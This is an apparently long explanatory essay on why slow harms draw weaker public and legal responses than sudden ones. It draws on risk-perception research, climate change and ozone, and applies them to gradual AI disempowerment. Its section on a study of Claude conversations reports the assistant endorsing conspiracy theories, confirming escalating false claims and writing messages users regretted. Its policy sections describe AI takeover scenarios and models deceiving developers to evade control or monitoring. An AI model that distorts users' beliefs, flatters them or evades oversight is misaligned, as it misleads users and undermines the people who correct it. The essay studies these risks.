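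The evidence is weakest for the link to each person's own social circle. In one experiment, the size of a participant's circle was only weakly correlated with the number of deaths she said would make her as frightened as possible (0.11, not statistically significant). The medians were close, at 77 people and 100 deaths, but 100 is also a convenient round number. Participants with circles smaller than the median did need fewer deaths to reach maximum fear (a median of 40, against 150 for everyone else). Two of the nine experiments had only 30 participants, or about ten for each death toll.

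All the deaths in these scenarios happened within a week, so the experiments don't compare fast harm with slow harm. They could still explain why people fear slow hazards less, if such hazards rarely threaten to kill everyone they know at once. They also suggest that raising a death toll from hundreds to billions might add surprisingly little fear, although participants rated no death toll above 1,000.

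McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, offer an evolutionary reason for fearing clustered deaths. In their mathematical model, a gene affects how much its carriers avoid different dangers. Some dangers kill carriers one at a time, and these losses average out across the group. Others occasionally kill a large share of the carriers together. Because the survivors' numbers grow by multiplication, one huge loss does more damage to long-run growth than the same number of deaths spread over time. If a catastrophe kills a proportion *p* of the carriers, natural selection should make people treat each death in it as worse than an ordinary death by this factor:

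inflation factor = −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

| Share of carriers killed together | Inflation factor |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 1.53 |
| 99% | 4.65 |

The top row is roughly the share of Americans who died on 11 September, and at that share the model gives no practical reason for extra fear. McNamara and colleagues write that avoiding planes makes no evolutionary sense today, except for someone travelling with a large proportion of her close relatives. They suggest that people inherited a feeling that suited small groups of relatives. The mathematics shows that such a feeling could have evolved, but not that it did.

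Timing might matter too. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, by Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, compares 100 deaths at once with ten deaths a year for ten years. It offers an explanation other than bias for the stronger reaction to the single disaster, based on how much each pattern reduces the population over time. If the 100 deaths all come at the start of the decade, the population loses more years of life than if they are spread through it. People may be reacting to some of that difference, but it would disappear if the single disaster came in the middle of the decade.

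### Small steps

Of these mechanisms, the failure to notice small changes is the most closely connected to slowness. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Gino and Bazerman had participants check another person's estimates of how much money was in jars of coins. The estimates jumped to an inflated level in one version and rose to it gradually in another. Participants accepted the inflated estimates more often after the gradual rise, and Gino and Bazerman concluded that people had partly failed to notice the change.

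A simple rule shows how this could happen. Suppose an inspector objects only when a figure is more than 10 per cent higher than the last one she accepted. If it rises by 5 per cent each time, she never objects, and after 20 rises it has grown to:

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times the original

Someone who compares each figure only with the previous one may not be alarmed by a series of small rises. The same total increase in one jump would alarm her immediately, and two small rises would be enough if she compared each figure with the original. So people can miss a slow change even when they are paying close attention, because they compare it with the recent past rather than the starting point. They might similarly stop noticing unusual weather as it becomes familiar.

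The experiments tested whether people objected to someone else's cheating, not whether they feared a danger. They also took place in a laboratory with little at stake, and many real watchdogs keep records. Another reason for caution is that Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in several papers, though not this one, and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the misconduct. A large independent replication would make the result much easier to rely on.

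### Losses that everyone shares

Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, tested whether people care less about a loss when others would suffer it too. They gave 91 people in Rome, mostly students, €20 each and a 5 per cent chance of losing it. In one condition, each person had a separate draw. In the other, a single draw applied to everyone in the session, so either all of them lost their money or nobody did.

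Each participant stated the most she would pay to remove the risk from her own earnings. The average was €2.21 when the draws were separate and €1.92 when everyone shared one draw, a fall of 13 per cent. Both figures are well above the expected loss:

0.05 × €20 = €1

Participants had good reason to answer honestly, because they paid a randomly chosen price only if it was below the amount they had stated. Each payment protected only the person who made it, so people couldn't have offered less in the hope that others would pay for them.

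It is less clear why participants offered less. Manghi and Di Cagno suggest that people mind a loss less when others share it. But participants who were generally more sensitive to losses didn't show a larger or smaller gap, and the regression as a whole explained essentially none of the variation in the gap. Social comparison is another possibility, since losing €20 leaves someone poorer than everyone else in the room only if the others don't lose it too.

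Manghi and Di Cagno also asked participants to imagine having €100,000. On average, they said they would pay about €54,000 to eliminate their risk of fatal illness and €42,000 to eliminate the risk of nuclear war. This gap is weak evidence of how sharing a risk with others affects concern, because participants may have thought illness more likely.

The larger problem is that a shared loss needn't be slow. In the experiment, the money would vanish just as suddenly in both conditions. If the result applies to AI at all, it should reduce alarm about an abrupt takeover, which would affect everyone together. Diffuse economic harm, in which one person loses her job and her neighbour keeps his, looks more like the condition with separate draws.

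### Limited worry

If people can only worry so much, urgent dangers could crowd out slow ones. Weber popularised this idea as the "finite pool of worry" in a 2006 article on why global warming didn't frighten people. She cited farmers in Argentina who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural test of whether people have a fixed pool of worry, since it gave nearly everyone something new to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) compared surveys of people in Britain from April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change, which should have fallen clearly if the pool were fixed.

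Attention is more likely than worry to have a fixed limit, since front pages have limited space and parliaments have limited time. A slow problem could therefore disappear from the news during a crisis even if people remained as worried about it as before.

### Which explanations apply to AI?

Researchers have tested few of these mechanisms on AI. Most of the next table is inference from other hazards.

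| Mechanism | Abrupt takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | no real examples, but plenty of films | few incidents that anyone would report | some: Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it |
| Attention | an attack would be obvious, but the preparation might not be | no particular event to look at | no direct test |
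| Clustered deaths | strong fear, if people believe the story | little fear, since nobody need die | no direct test |
| Small steps | may apply to growing trust in AI beforehand | applies to each transfer of control | some, from conversations with an AI assistant |
| Shared losses | less alarm | less alarm if everyone loses influence together | no direct test |
| Limited worry | could crowd out slower harms | could lose out to more urgent dangers | Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of it |

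The availability heuristic fits the survey results well. Misinformation and scams cause diffuse damage, but they also produce a steady supply of incidents, and people worry about them more than about superintelligence. Gradual disempowerment may not produce many incidents. A newspaper can report that a fake video fooled thousands of voters, but it can't easily report that people had slightly less influence over their government this month than last.

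Findings about how people react to many deaths at once are harder to apply to AI catastrophes. A limited AI disaster might provoke a response like the one to the September 11 attacks in 2001, but a takeover like the one in *AI 2027* would leave almost no survivors to react.

### Do people notice when they hand decisions to AI?

The best direct evidence concerns individuals who rely on an AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, a user might ask whether her partner is manipulative, accept Claude's verdict and send him a message that Claude wrote.

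Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Most of these figures measure the potential for harm, since Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what users did afterwards.

Claude models classified the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of their ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only when the human had answered "severe". The rates are therefore rough, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

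Users often seemed to welcome the loss of autonomy. They asked Claude what to do, what to say and who was right, and usually accepted the answers with little resistance. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and they may have been approving of something else. Still, if users had felt they were losing something, we would expect lower ratings.

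Whether users later noticed a problem seems to have depended on what happened next. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, got a bad reaction and regretted it at once. Most people who came to believe a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed expressed no regret, and such conversations got above-average ratings. A partner's hurt reply comes quickly and is easy to connect to the message, whereas a false belief may never cause an obvious failure.

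That contrast is suggestive, but the method exaggerates it. Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, so it is unsurprising that users rated those conversations badly. People who regretted an action but never told Claude wouldn't appear.

There is also weak evidence of the small-steps problem. In most of the conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on, and users built each new claim on one Claude had already confirmed. But nobody compared these users with others who met the most extreme claim straight away, so we can't tell whether the gradual build-up made them more willing to accept it.

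Among conversations that users rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Users may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have started giving feedback.

The study can't show a slow loss of autonomy over months, because it examined each conversation separately. A user who let Claude choose her words in January, her job in June and her friends in December might produce three conversations that each looked fairly harmless. Measuring the gradual loss would require following the same people over time and comparing their later decisions with their early ones.

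## Did climate change draw a weak response because it was slow?

Slowness probably made climate change feel less urgent, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak response. Large majorities came to see climate change as a serious threat, but emissions kept rising. Governments dealt fairly quickly with the thinning of the ozone layer, which was slow and invisible too. Nobody has lived through a slow AI catastrophe, so these two cases are some of the best real evidence of how people respond to slow dangers.

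### Worry and experience

Weber (2006) gives the best-known psychological explanation in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. She argues that people act on a danger when it worries them, and that worry comes mainly from personal experience. A risk they know from statistics but hardly feel in daily life therefore raises little alarm. In 2006 most people knew global warming only that way. Climate scientists had often seen its effects in the Arctic for themselves and were used to trusting models, so it makes sense that they worried more.

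Weber supports this with an experiment on two decks of cards. Every card in the safe deck paid $9. In the other, 90 per cent of the cards paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so both decks averaged $9 a card. Some people learned about the decks by drawing as many practice cards as they liked, and only 24 per cent of them chose the safe deck. Among people who saw the odds on a pie chart, 72 per cent chose it. Weber's explanation is that people who learn from experience give most weight to recent draws, and a rare bad card usually hasn't come up recently, though they overreact right after one does.

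Rarity can't be the whole explanation. When the choice was between a certain $1 and an even chance of $2, 58 per cent of the people who drew practice cards took the certain dollar, compared with 24 per cent of those who saw the chart. Neither outcome was rare, and this time experience made people more cautious. The experiment is also weak evidence about slowness, because rare disasters, such as flash floods, can be fast. Weber addressed slowness more directly in a later article, *What shapes perceptions of climate change?* (2010), where she wrote that slow change in average conditions is hard to detect from personal experience.

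In the 2006 article, Weber also considered where climate change belongs on the map of dread and unknown risk. People who picture a smooth rise in temperature may think the danger is familiar and controllable, since they could move somewhere cooler. Weber thought only rapid, catastrophic change and the prospect of global hardship for future generations could provoke a gut reaction. Researchers have since tested part of that prediction by telling people that the climate could change abruptly.

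### How soon does strange weather become normal?

Weber expected people to start worrying about global warming once they felt its effects themselves, though perhaps too late to do much about it. That may be too optimistic, because people who live through a slow change also get used to it.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how long people keep noticing unusual weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They then calculated how far each week's temperature was from the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990.

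People tweeted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than usual, or when a hot, humid week was hotter than usual. But in counties where the same unusual cold had returned every year for more than five years, it no longer produced extra tweets. Unusual heat seemed to become normal even sooner, although that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues concluded that people compare the weather with what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

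If that's right, people notice how fast the climate is changing and hardly notice how far it has changed. With steady warming:

apparent warming ≈ warming per year × average age of the weather people remember

Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents compare each year with the weather five years before. They will notice about 0.25°C of warming after ten years, and still only 0.25°C after 80 years, when the town is 4°C hotter. If the town warmed by 4°C in eight years instead, they would notice about 2.5°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to climate projections with very high emissions and found that, for the rest of the century, temperatures would stay only slightly above what Americans would expect. In 26 per cent of years, the weather would seem cooler than normal.

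People stopped remarking on the weather, but it kept affecting their mood. Tweets on other subjects were gloomier in unusually hot or cold weeks, even after five to ten years of the same conditions.

This is good evidence that slow change can pass without comment, but weaker evidence that it doesn't alarm people, because those who have stopped tweeting about the heat may still worry about the climate. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the study doesn't show any effect on what people believe about climate change. It also cites earlier research in which political views and perceived scientific agreement explained whether people blamed a warm winter on climate change better than actual temperatures did.

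### The bathtub error

People may also put off action because they misunderstand how long the climate takes to respond. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a short description of how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and a scenario in which its concentration rises to 400 parts per million (a level the real atmosphere passed around 2015) and levels off by 2100. The students drew how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants would remove each year, and then how much people could emit.

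The atmosphere works like a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open:

change in the amount of water = inflow − outflow

If 10 litres run into a bath each minute and 5 drain out, the bath gains 5 litres a minute. The water keeps rising if the tap is left alone, and rises more slowly if the inflow is cut to 7 litres. It stops rising when the inflow drops to 5. Emissions at the time were about double what nature removed, so they would have had to fall by about half just to keep the concentration in the atmosphere from rising.

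Even so, 84 per cent of the students drew curves that broke this rule. Nearly two-thirds thought the concentration could level off while emissions stayed permanently above removal, which is like expecting a bath to stop filling while the tap runs faster than the drain. They typically drew emissions with the same shape as the concentration. Three-fifths of these students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

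People who make the bathtub error expect warming to stop soon after emissions stop growing, so they think it is safe to wait. In a 2007 survey, 54 per cent of Americans wanted to wait or go slowly on cutting emissions. Unlike Weber's explanation, this one doesn't require people to be calm, because they can find climate change frightening and still believe there is plenty of time to deal with it.

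Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that such misunderstandings may explain low support for emission cuts better than impatience or scientific uncertainty does. Their experiments show that these misunderstandings are common, even among highly educated people, but don't show that correcting them would change anyone's vote. Some students may also have understood the problem but struggled to draw it.

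### A lake that stops freezing

If people overlook gradual change, a graph that makes the same trend look sudden should make it seem worse. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 799 Americans and a fictional town. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the local lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends, and the underlying change was gradual in both.

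On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town 7.5 on average, while those who saw the temperature graph rated it 6.6. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. Records from five real lakes produced a similar difference (7.8 against 6.7).

Liu and colleagues think the lake graph creates an illusion of a sudden shift. Temperatures vary so much from winter to winter that a small change looks like ordinary variation. A lake that used to freeze most years and now rarely does seems to have switched from one state to another. In a follow-up experiment, 73 per cent of people shown the lake graph reported a point where the pattern had changed, compared with 56 per cent of those shown the temperature graph.

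The averages from that experiment suggest that the illusion explains only a small part of the effect. The two kinds of graph differed by about 0.74 points in perceived impact. Among people looking at the same kind of graph, those who saw a turning point gave ratings about 0.85 points higher than those who didn't. The extra 17 per cent of people who saw one therefore account for roughly:

0.17 × 0.85 ≈ 0.14 points

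That is about a fifth of the total difference. The true share could be larger, because a yes-or-no question is a crude way to measure how sudden a change looks. But the lake graph probably affects people in other ways too. It is easier to read, and people can't skate on a lake that doesn't freeze. When Liu and colleagues replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with neutral temperature labels, it made a difference only where the trend was unclear.

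People who saw the temperature graph weren't indifferent either. Their rating was 6.6 out of 10, and in another experiment people who saw such a graph gave higher ratings than people who saw no data.

### Sudden threats and gradual ones

In *We care, but delegate*, Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in Italy after publicly registering their hypotheses. Participants watched a video about natural disasters that climate change could bring to Italy, the migration it could cause, or an unrelated topic, the Earth's movements. The researchers intended the disasters to represent a sudden threat and migration a gradual one.

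In an online experiment with 693 adults, the disaster video raised environmental concern by nearly 0.4 standard deviations compared with the unrelated video, while the migration video had no clear effect. The disaster video also increased hypothetical donations to environmental causes. In a laboratory experiment with 451 students, it raised real donations to Greenpeace by 0.24 standard deviations.

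The videos differed in subject as well as speed, so this result doesn't establish that slowness reduces alarm. The migration video increased hypothetical donations to a project for migrants by 0.40 standard deviations. Viewers may just have wanted to help with whichever problem they had heard about.

Greater concern also didn't make people cooperate more. In the students' game, four players could pay into a shared fund to reduce the risk that everyone would lose money. When the chance of a loss was 90 per cent, students who had watched the disaster video thought people should contribute more, but they didn't contribute more themselves. Capezzone and colleagues suspect these students expected the other players to contribute too little.

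A German-language experiment from 2020, also preregistered, came closer to isolating the effect of speed. Some of its 381 participants read that, without emission cuts, temperatures would rise at a constant rate, and saw a graph with a straight line. Others read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, called tipping points, and saw a curve that became steeper. A third group read a general text about climate change, and a fourth read nothing.

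People who read about tipping points rated abrupt changes as more likely than people who read about steady warming did (5.57 against 4.81 out of 7). But they didn't see climate change as riskier, more catastrophic or less controllable, and didn't feel worse about it. A statistical comparison of all four groups favoured no difference in perceived risk by about 80 to 1. People who read either forecast offered environmental groups about €7 more of a possible €50 prize than people who read nothing, and it made no difference whether the forecast was steady or abrupt.

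This is the most direct evidence that a faster version of climate change wouldn't have alarmed people more. It is seriously limited, though, because participants' negative feelings about climate change already averaged 6.3 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. The warning was also abstract, with no dates or places. Early studies of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about an abrupt change in the climate, found that viewers became more concerned, but follow-up studies had inconsistent results. The film also shows disasters such as a wave flooding Manhattan, so it doesn't test the effect of speed alone.

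### Concern without much action

Many Europeans were worried about climate change, which suggests that a lack of alarm was not the main problem. Capezzone and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 75 per cent of Europeans recognised climate change as a serious threat but only 40 per cent had taken steps to reduce their own carbon footprint. At least 35 per cent therefore saw the threat but had taken no such steps. Global carbon emissions reached a record 36.8 billion tonnes the following year.

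They also cite a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, published in 2024 by Peter Andre and colleagues. It found that 89 per cent wanted their government to do more about global warming, and 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income every month to fight it. On average, people thought that only 43 per cent of others in their country would do the same. These figures probably overstate what people would give, since respondents didn't have to pay anything, but they are very hard to reconcile with the claim that the public doesn't care.

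In the 2000s, majorities supported doing something about climate change, but it ranked far behind the economy, war and terrorism in surveys of people's greatest worries. Slowness probably did the most damage by keeping climate change a low priority. A voter who sincerely wants emissions to fall may still choose a candidate because of this year's prices, and she can do the same next year.

Worry may also fade too soon. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people do one thing about a danger, feel better and stop. Argentine farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate their crops (a correlation of −0.52) or buy crop insurance (−0.47). However, a farmer with a full grain store may need less insurance.

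Paul Slovic, who helped found the psychometric paradigm, accepts that slowness is part of the problem. In an interview with Climate Access, an organisation for climate communicators, he said that climate change "sneaks up on you" and doesn't arouse strong fear. But he thought there was already enough knowledge and concern, and that the main task was for governments and industry to make doing the right thing easy and affordable.

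### Who pays and who benefits?

There are good reasons for inaction that have little to do with anyone's feelings. People pay for emission cuts now, while most of the benefits come decades later and often in other countries. Each country therefore has an incentive to let others do the work, a problem economists call free-riding:

net gain to a country = its share of the world's benefit − its own cost

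Suppose a country would suffer 5 per cent of the world's climate damage, and could prevent $100 billion of worldwide damage by spending $10 billion. If it acted alone, the world as a whole would be $90 billion better off, but the country would be $5 billion worse off, because it would avoid only $5 billion of damage to itself. That loss would be the same however much its citizens feared climate change.

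Fossil fuel companies had even stronger reasons to resist. From the late 1970s onwards, ExxonMobil's own scientists accurately forecast global warming, while the company publicly emphasised how uncertain the science was. Slovic adds that some people reject evidence of climate change because they dislike the regulations it seems to call for.

These explanations partly depend on slowness. The benefits of cutting emissions lie in the future because the climate responds slowly, and companies can more easily spread doubt about damage that nobody can see yet. But both effects come from the delay before the damage starts, not from how gradually it unfolds. A catastrophe that began 50 years after the emissions and unfolded within a week would create the same incentive to wait.

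### Why did ozone turn out differently?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They drift up into the stratosphere over several years and destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Nobody can see the ozone layer thinning, and the extra skin cancers can take decades to appear. If slow, invisible harms can't provoke a strong response, ozone depletion shouldn't have provoked one.

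The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by about the end of the 1990s. Governments later strengthened the protocol into an almost complete ban.

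One popular explanation is that the "ozone hole" gave people something to picture. In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, and satellite images soon showed the size of the affected area. People can easily understand a hole in a protective shield, and they already dreaded cancer. The hole was also a surprise, since existing models hadn't predicted it.

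The timing makes it hard to give the image most of the credit. The American ban on spray cans came seven years before the discovery. Countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, the framework for the Montreal Protocol, two months before the British team published its results. When governments signed the Protocol, scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had left the hole out of their discussions. The hole probably did more to speed up the later bans, after scientists had confirmed its cause.

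Cheap substitutes better explain why CFCs drew a stronger response than climate change. Spray-can manufacturers could switch to other propellants or simple pumps almost immediately. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, but in 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, said it could produce alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs brought in only a few per cent of DuPont's revenue, and it could expect to profit from selling the replacements. DuPont had opposed regulation for years, so industry resistance alone can't explain why the climate response was so much weaker.

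The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the costs and benefits for the United States in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The Kyoto Protocol was a 1997 climate treaty that the United States never ratified.

| Treaty | Estimated cost to the United States | Estimated benefit to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $325 billion | $12 billion |

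By these estimates, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done the same, so it had little reason to free-ride. The figures are rough, and the one for Kyoto relies on a fairly low estimate of climate damage. But even if the benefits of Montreal were ten times smaller and those of Kyoto ten times larger, only Montreal would be worth the cost to the United States.

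The ozone case is also evidence against the idea that the public must understand delays before governments can act. CFCs build up in the atmosphere much as carbon dioxide does, and some last for around a century. Scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until the 2060s. Few voters could have explained this in 1987, but governments still agreed on a treaty. Public understanding probably matters more when a policy raises petrol prices than when it changes the contents of spray cans.

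Two cases can't show exactly how much slowness matters. Ozone depletion threatened people with cancer, came from a small industry and was cheap to stop, and any of these could have offset its slowness. But the ozone case shows that a slow, invisible harm can lead to a strong international response before most people have felt any effect.

### What carries over to AI?

AI is changing much faster than the climate. If people judge AI by what they remember from about five years ago, as Americans seem to judge the weather, they should easily notice the change, because ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021. But gradual disempowerment could proceed more slowly than the technology, since it depends on companies, laws and habits. Nobody knows how soon people get used to leaving a decision to AI, and it could take much less than five years.

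The bathtub error probably does apply to AI. Suppose organisations hand another 5 per cent of their decisions to AI every year and never take any back. Someone might think the situation has stabilised because the rate of adoption is constant, even though human control is shrinking every year.

No single agreed number measures how much control people have. Scientists can measure ozone, carbon dioxide and temperature, and the Montreal Protocol could require percentage cuts because governments could count tonnes of CFCs. Labour's share of income would capture part of people's economic influence, but it couldn't show whether voters still shaped government policy. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the public might notice yes-or-no indicators more readily than a gradual index. For example, a government could report each year whether an official can still overrule an AI system's decision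 about someone's benefits. But this could give false reassurance, because officials may never use that power.

Like CFC production, the most advanced AI development is concentrated in a small number of companies, which governments can inspect far more easily than every car and boiler. DuPont, though, could sell a substitute that did the same job without destroying ozone. An AI developer can make its product safer in many ways, but if the product replaces human workers, a version that didn't would be much less valuable to many customers. AI is also the main business of several leading developers, so they have more to lose from restrictions than DuPont did from limits on CFCs. If one country restricted AI and others didn't, it might fall behind its rivals, which makes the incentives look more like those of climate change than those of ozone depletion.

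Users also feel the benefits of AI immediately, as drivers and homeowners do with fossil fuels. Slovic doubted that people would give up comfort and convenience for a distant, diffuse goal unless they were already in a crisis. The ozone treaty avoided that problem because a refrigerator keeps food just as cold without CFCs. With AI, the same act can bring both the convenience and the loss of control. Someone who lets an assistant make a decision saves the time it would take to make it herself, and no substitute can save her all of that time while leaving the decision with her.

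## Do laws and official responses favour sudden AI harms?

American laws on advanced AI favour sudden harms, or at least harms that come from a single incident. California and New York both define catastrophic AI risk in a way that leaves out mass unemployment, gradual disempowerment and epistemic erosion. Britain, however, keeps an official list of slow risks that includes AI. Dread may have shaped the American definitions, but another possible reason is that sudden harms are easier to prove and to blame on someone.

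### Why one accident can change policy

The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it had high signal potential, meaning that people took it as a warning about reactors in general. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) write in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that it devastated the company that owned the plant and may have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. A standard risk assessment, which multiplies the probability of an accident by the direct damage, would miss nearly all of these effects.

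Kasperson and colleagues call this process social amplification. News of an accident passes through scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and friends, who each select, interpret and pass on some of the information, and can make the danger seem larger or smaller. Kasperson's group gives radon in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (cancer-causing mould poisons) in peanut butter as examples of hazards that got too little attention. All four harm people a few at a time, but they aren't all slow, since a car crash takes seconds while the other three cause disease gradually.

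They also suggest that the wider effects of an accident often depend less on deaths and injuries than on how people judge the response. People ask whether the authorities can control the risk, whether officials acted fairly and whether someone is to blame, though a slow harm often has no obvious culprit.

Kasperson and colleagues call their framework "fledgling". It is hard to test because it can explain a strong public reaction as the result of someone amplifying the risk, and a weak one as the result of someone playing it down.

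There is a simpler reason to react strongly to a harmless accident, which is that it can be very strong evidence. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a type of reactor is unsafe. An unsafe reactor has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and a safe one has a 0.01 per cent chance. When an accident happens, she should update like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of an accident if unsafe ÷ chance if safe)

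(1 ÷ 9) × (1% ÷ 0.01%) ≈ 11 to 1

She should now be about 92 per cent sure that the reactor is unsafe, even if nobody was hurt. But if a familiar hazard kills as many people this year as everyone expected, she learns almost nothing about how dangerous it is, although those deaths matter just as much.

A trend can be just as informative as an accident if someone keeps count. Suppose each month's employment figures are 1.5 times as likely if AI is permanently reducing the demand for workers as they would be if it isn't. One month of such figures would raise a 10 per cent suspicion to only 14 per cent. But if each month is independent evidence, a year of them is stronger evidence than the reactor accident:

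1.5¹² ≈ 130

No single month's figures would be front-page news. An official who judged each month separately would never become alarmed, but one who combined the figures would, by the end of the year, be over 90 per cent sure there was a problem.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must also come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

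- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The takeover in *AI 2027* would easily qualify, but gradual disempowerment wouldn't, because it involves no single incident, and losing political influence is neither an injury nor damage to property. A company that replaces its staff with AI isn't doing any of the three things on the list, no matter how many people lose their jobs.

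The single-incident test is about concentration rather than onset speed. A virus that an AI helped to design could spread for years, and all the deaths would probably count as one incident. But suppose criminals used AI agents in 1,000 separate attacks on hospitals, and each attack killed 50 people:

1,000 × 50 = 50,000 deaths

None of these attacks would reach the threshold of *more than* 50. The law doesn't define "incident", so a court might treat a coordinated campaign as a single one, but that would be much harder if the criminals were unconnected. The problem is realistic because AI-assisted cyberattacks increased in the autumn of 2026, and many small attacks can together do a lot of damage.

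SB 53 excludes some very sudden harms. It doesn't count falls in the value of shares, so a stock market crash that wiped out $1 trillion in a day wouldn't qualify on that basis. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft that set the threshold at more than 100 victims or $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The final law requires fewer victims and no longer mentions rights in money.

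California requires companies to report some warning signs before anyone is hurt. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most types of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but one requires no harm. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly increases catastrophic risk. This rule applies the idea of signal potential, but only to the kinds of catastrophe the law lists.

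The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and also excludes losses on shares. Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Enforcement will start in January 2027, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

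Officials could bring up slow harms later more easily in New York than in California. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of advanced models and their developers, but this review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office will publish yearly reports from 2028 and can recommend any change to the law.

### The European code and the companies' own rules

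The European Union's rules cover at least one slow harm that the American laws leave out. The EU's main guidance for the most advanced models is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

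OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's plan for meeting both the Californian law and the European code. It covers cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". Manipulation isn't on California's list, so it presumably comes from the European code. OpenAI's definition includes election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. This only partly covers epistemic erosion, because people can slowly stop checking what their AI assistants tell them without anyone running a campaign.

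OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. This is sensible for a slow harm, because no test before release can show how ten years of using an assistant will change what a society believes.

The company's own priorities are in a separate document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI gives a danger its closest attention only if it passes five tests:

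- There is a plausible way for advanced AI to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the AI abilities that would make the harm possible.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm wasn't possible in the same way, or on the same scale, before advanced AI.
- The harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or nobody could put it right.

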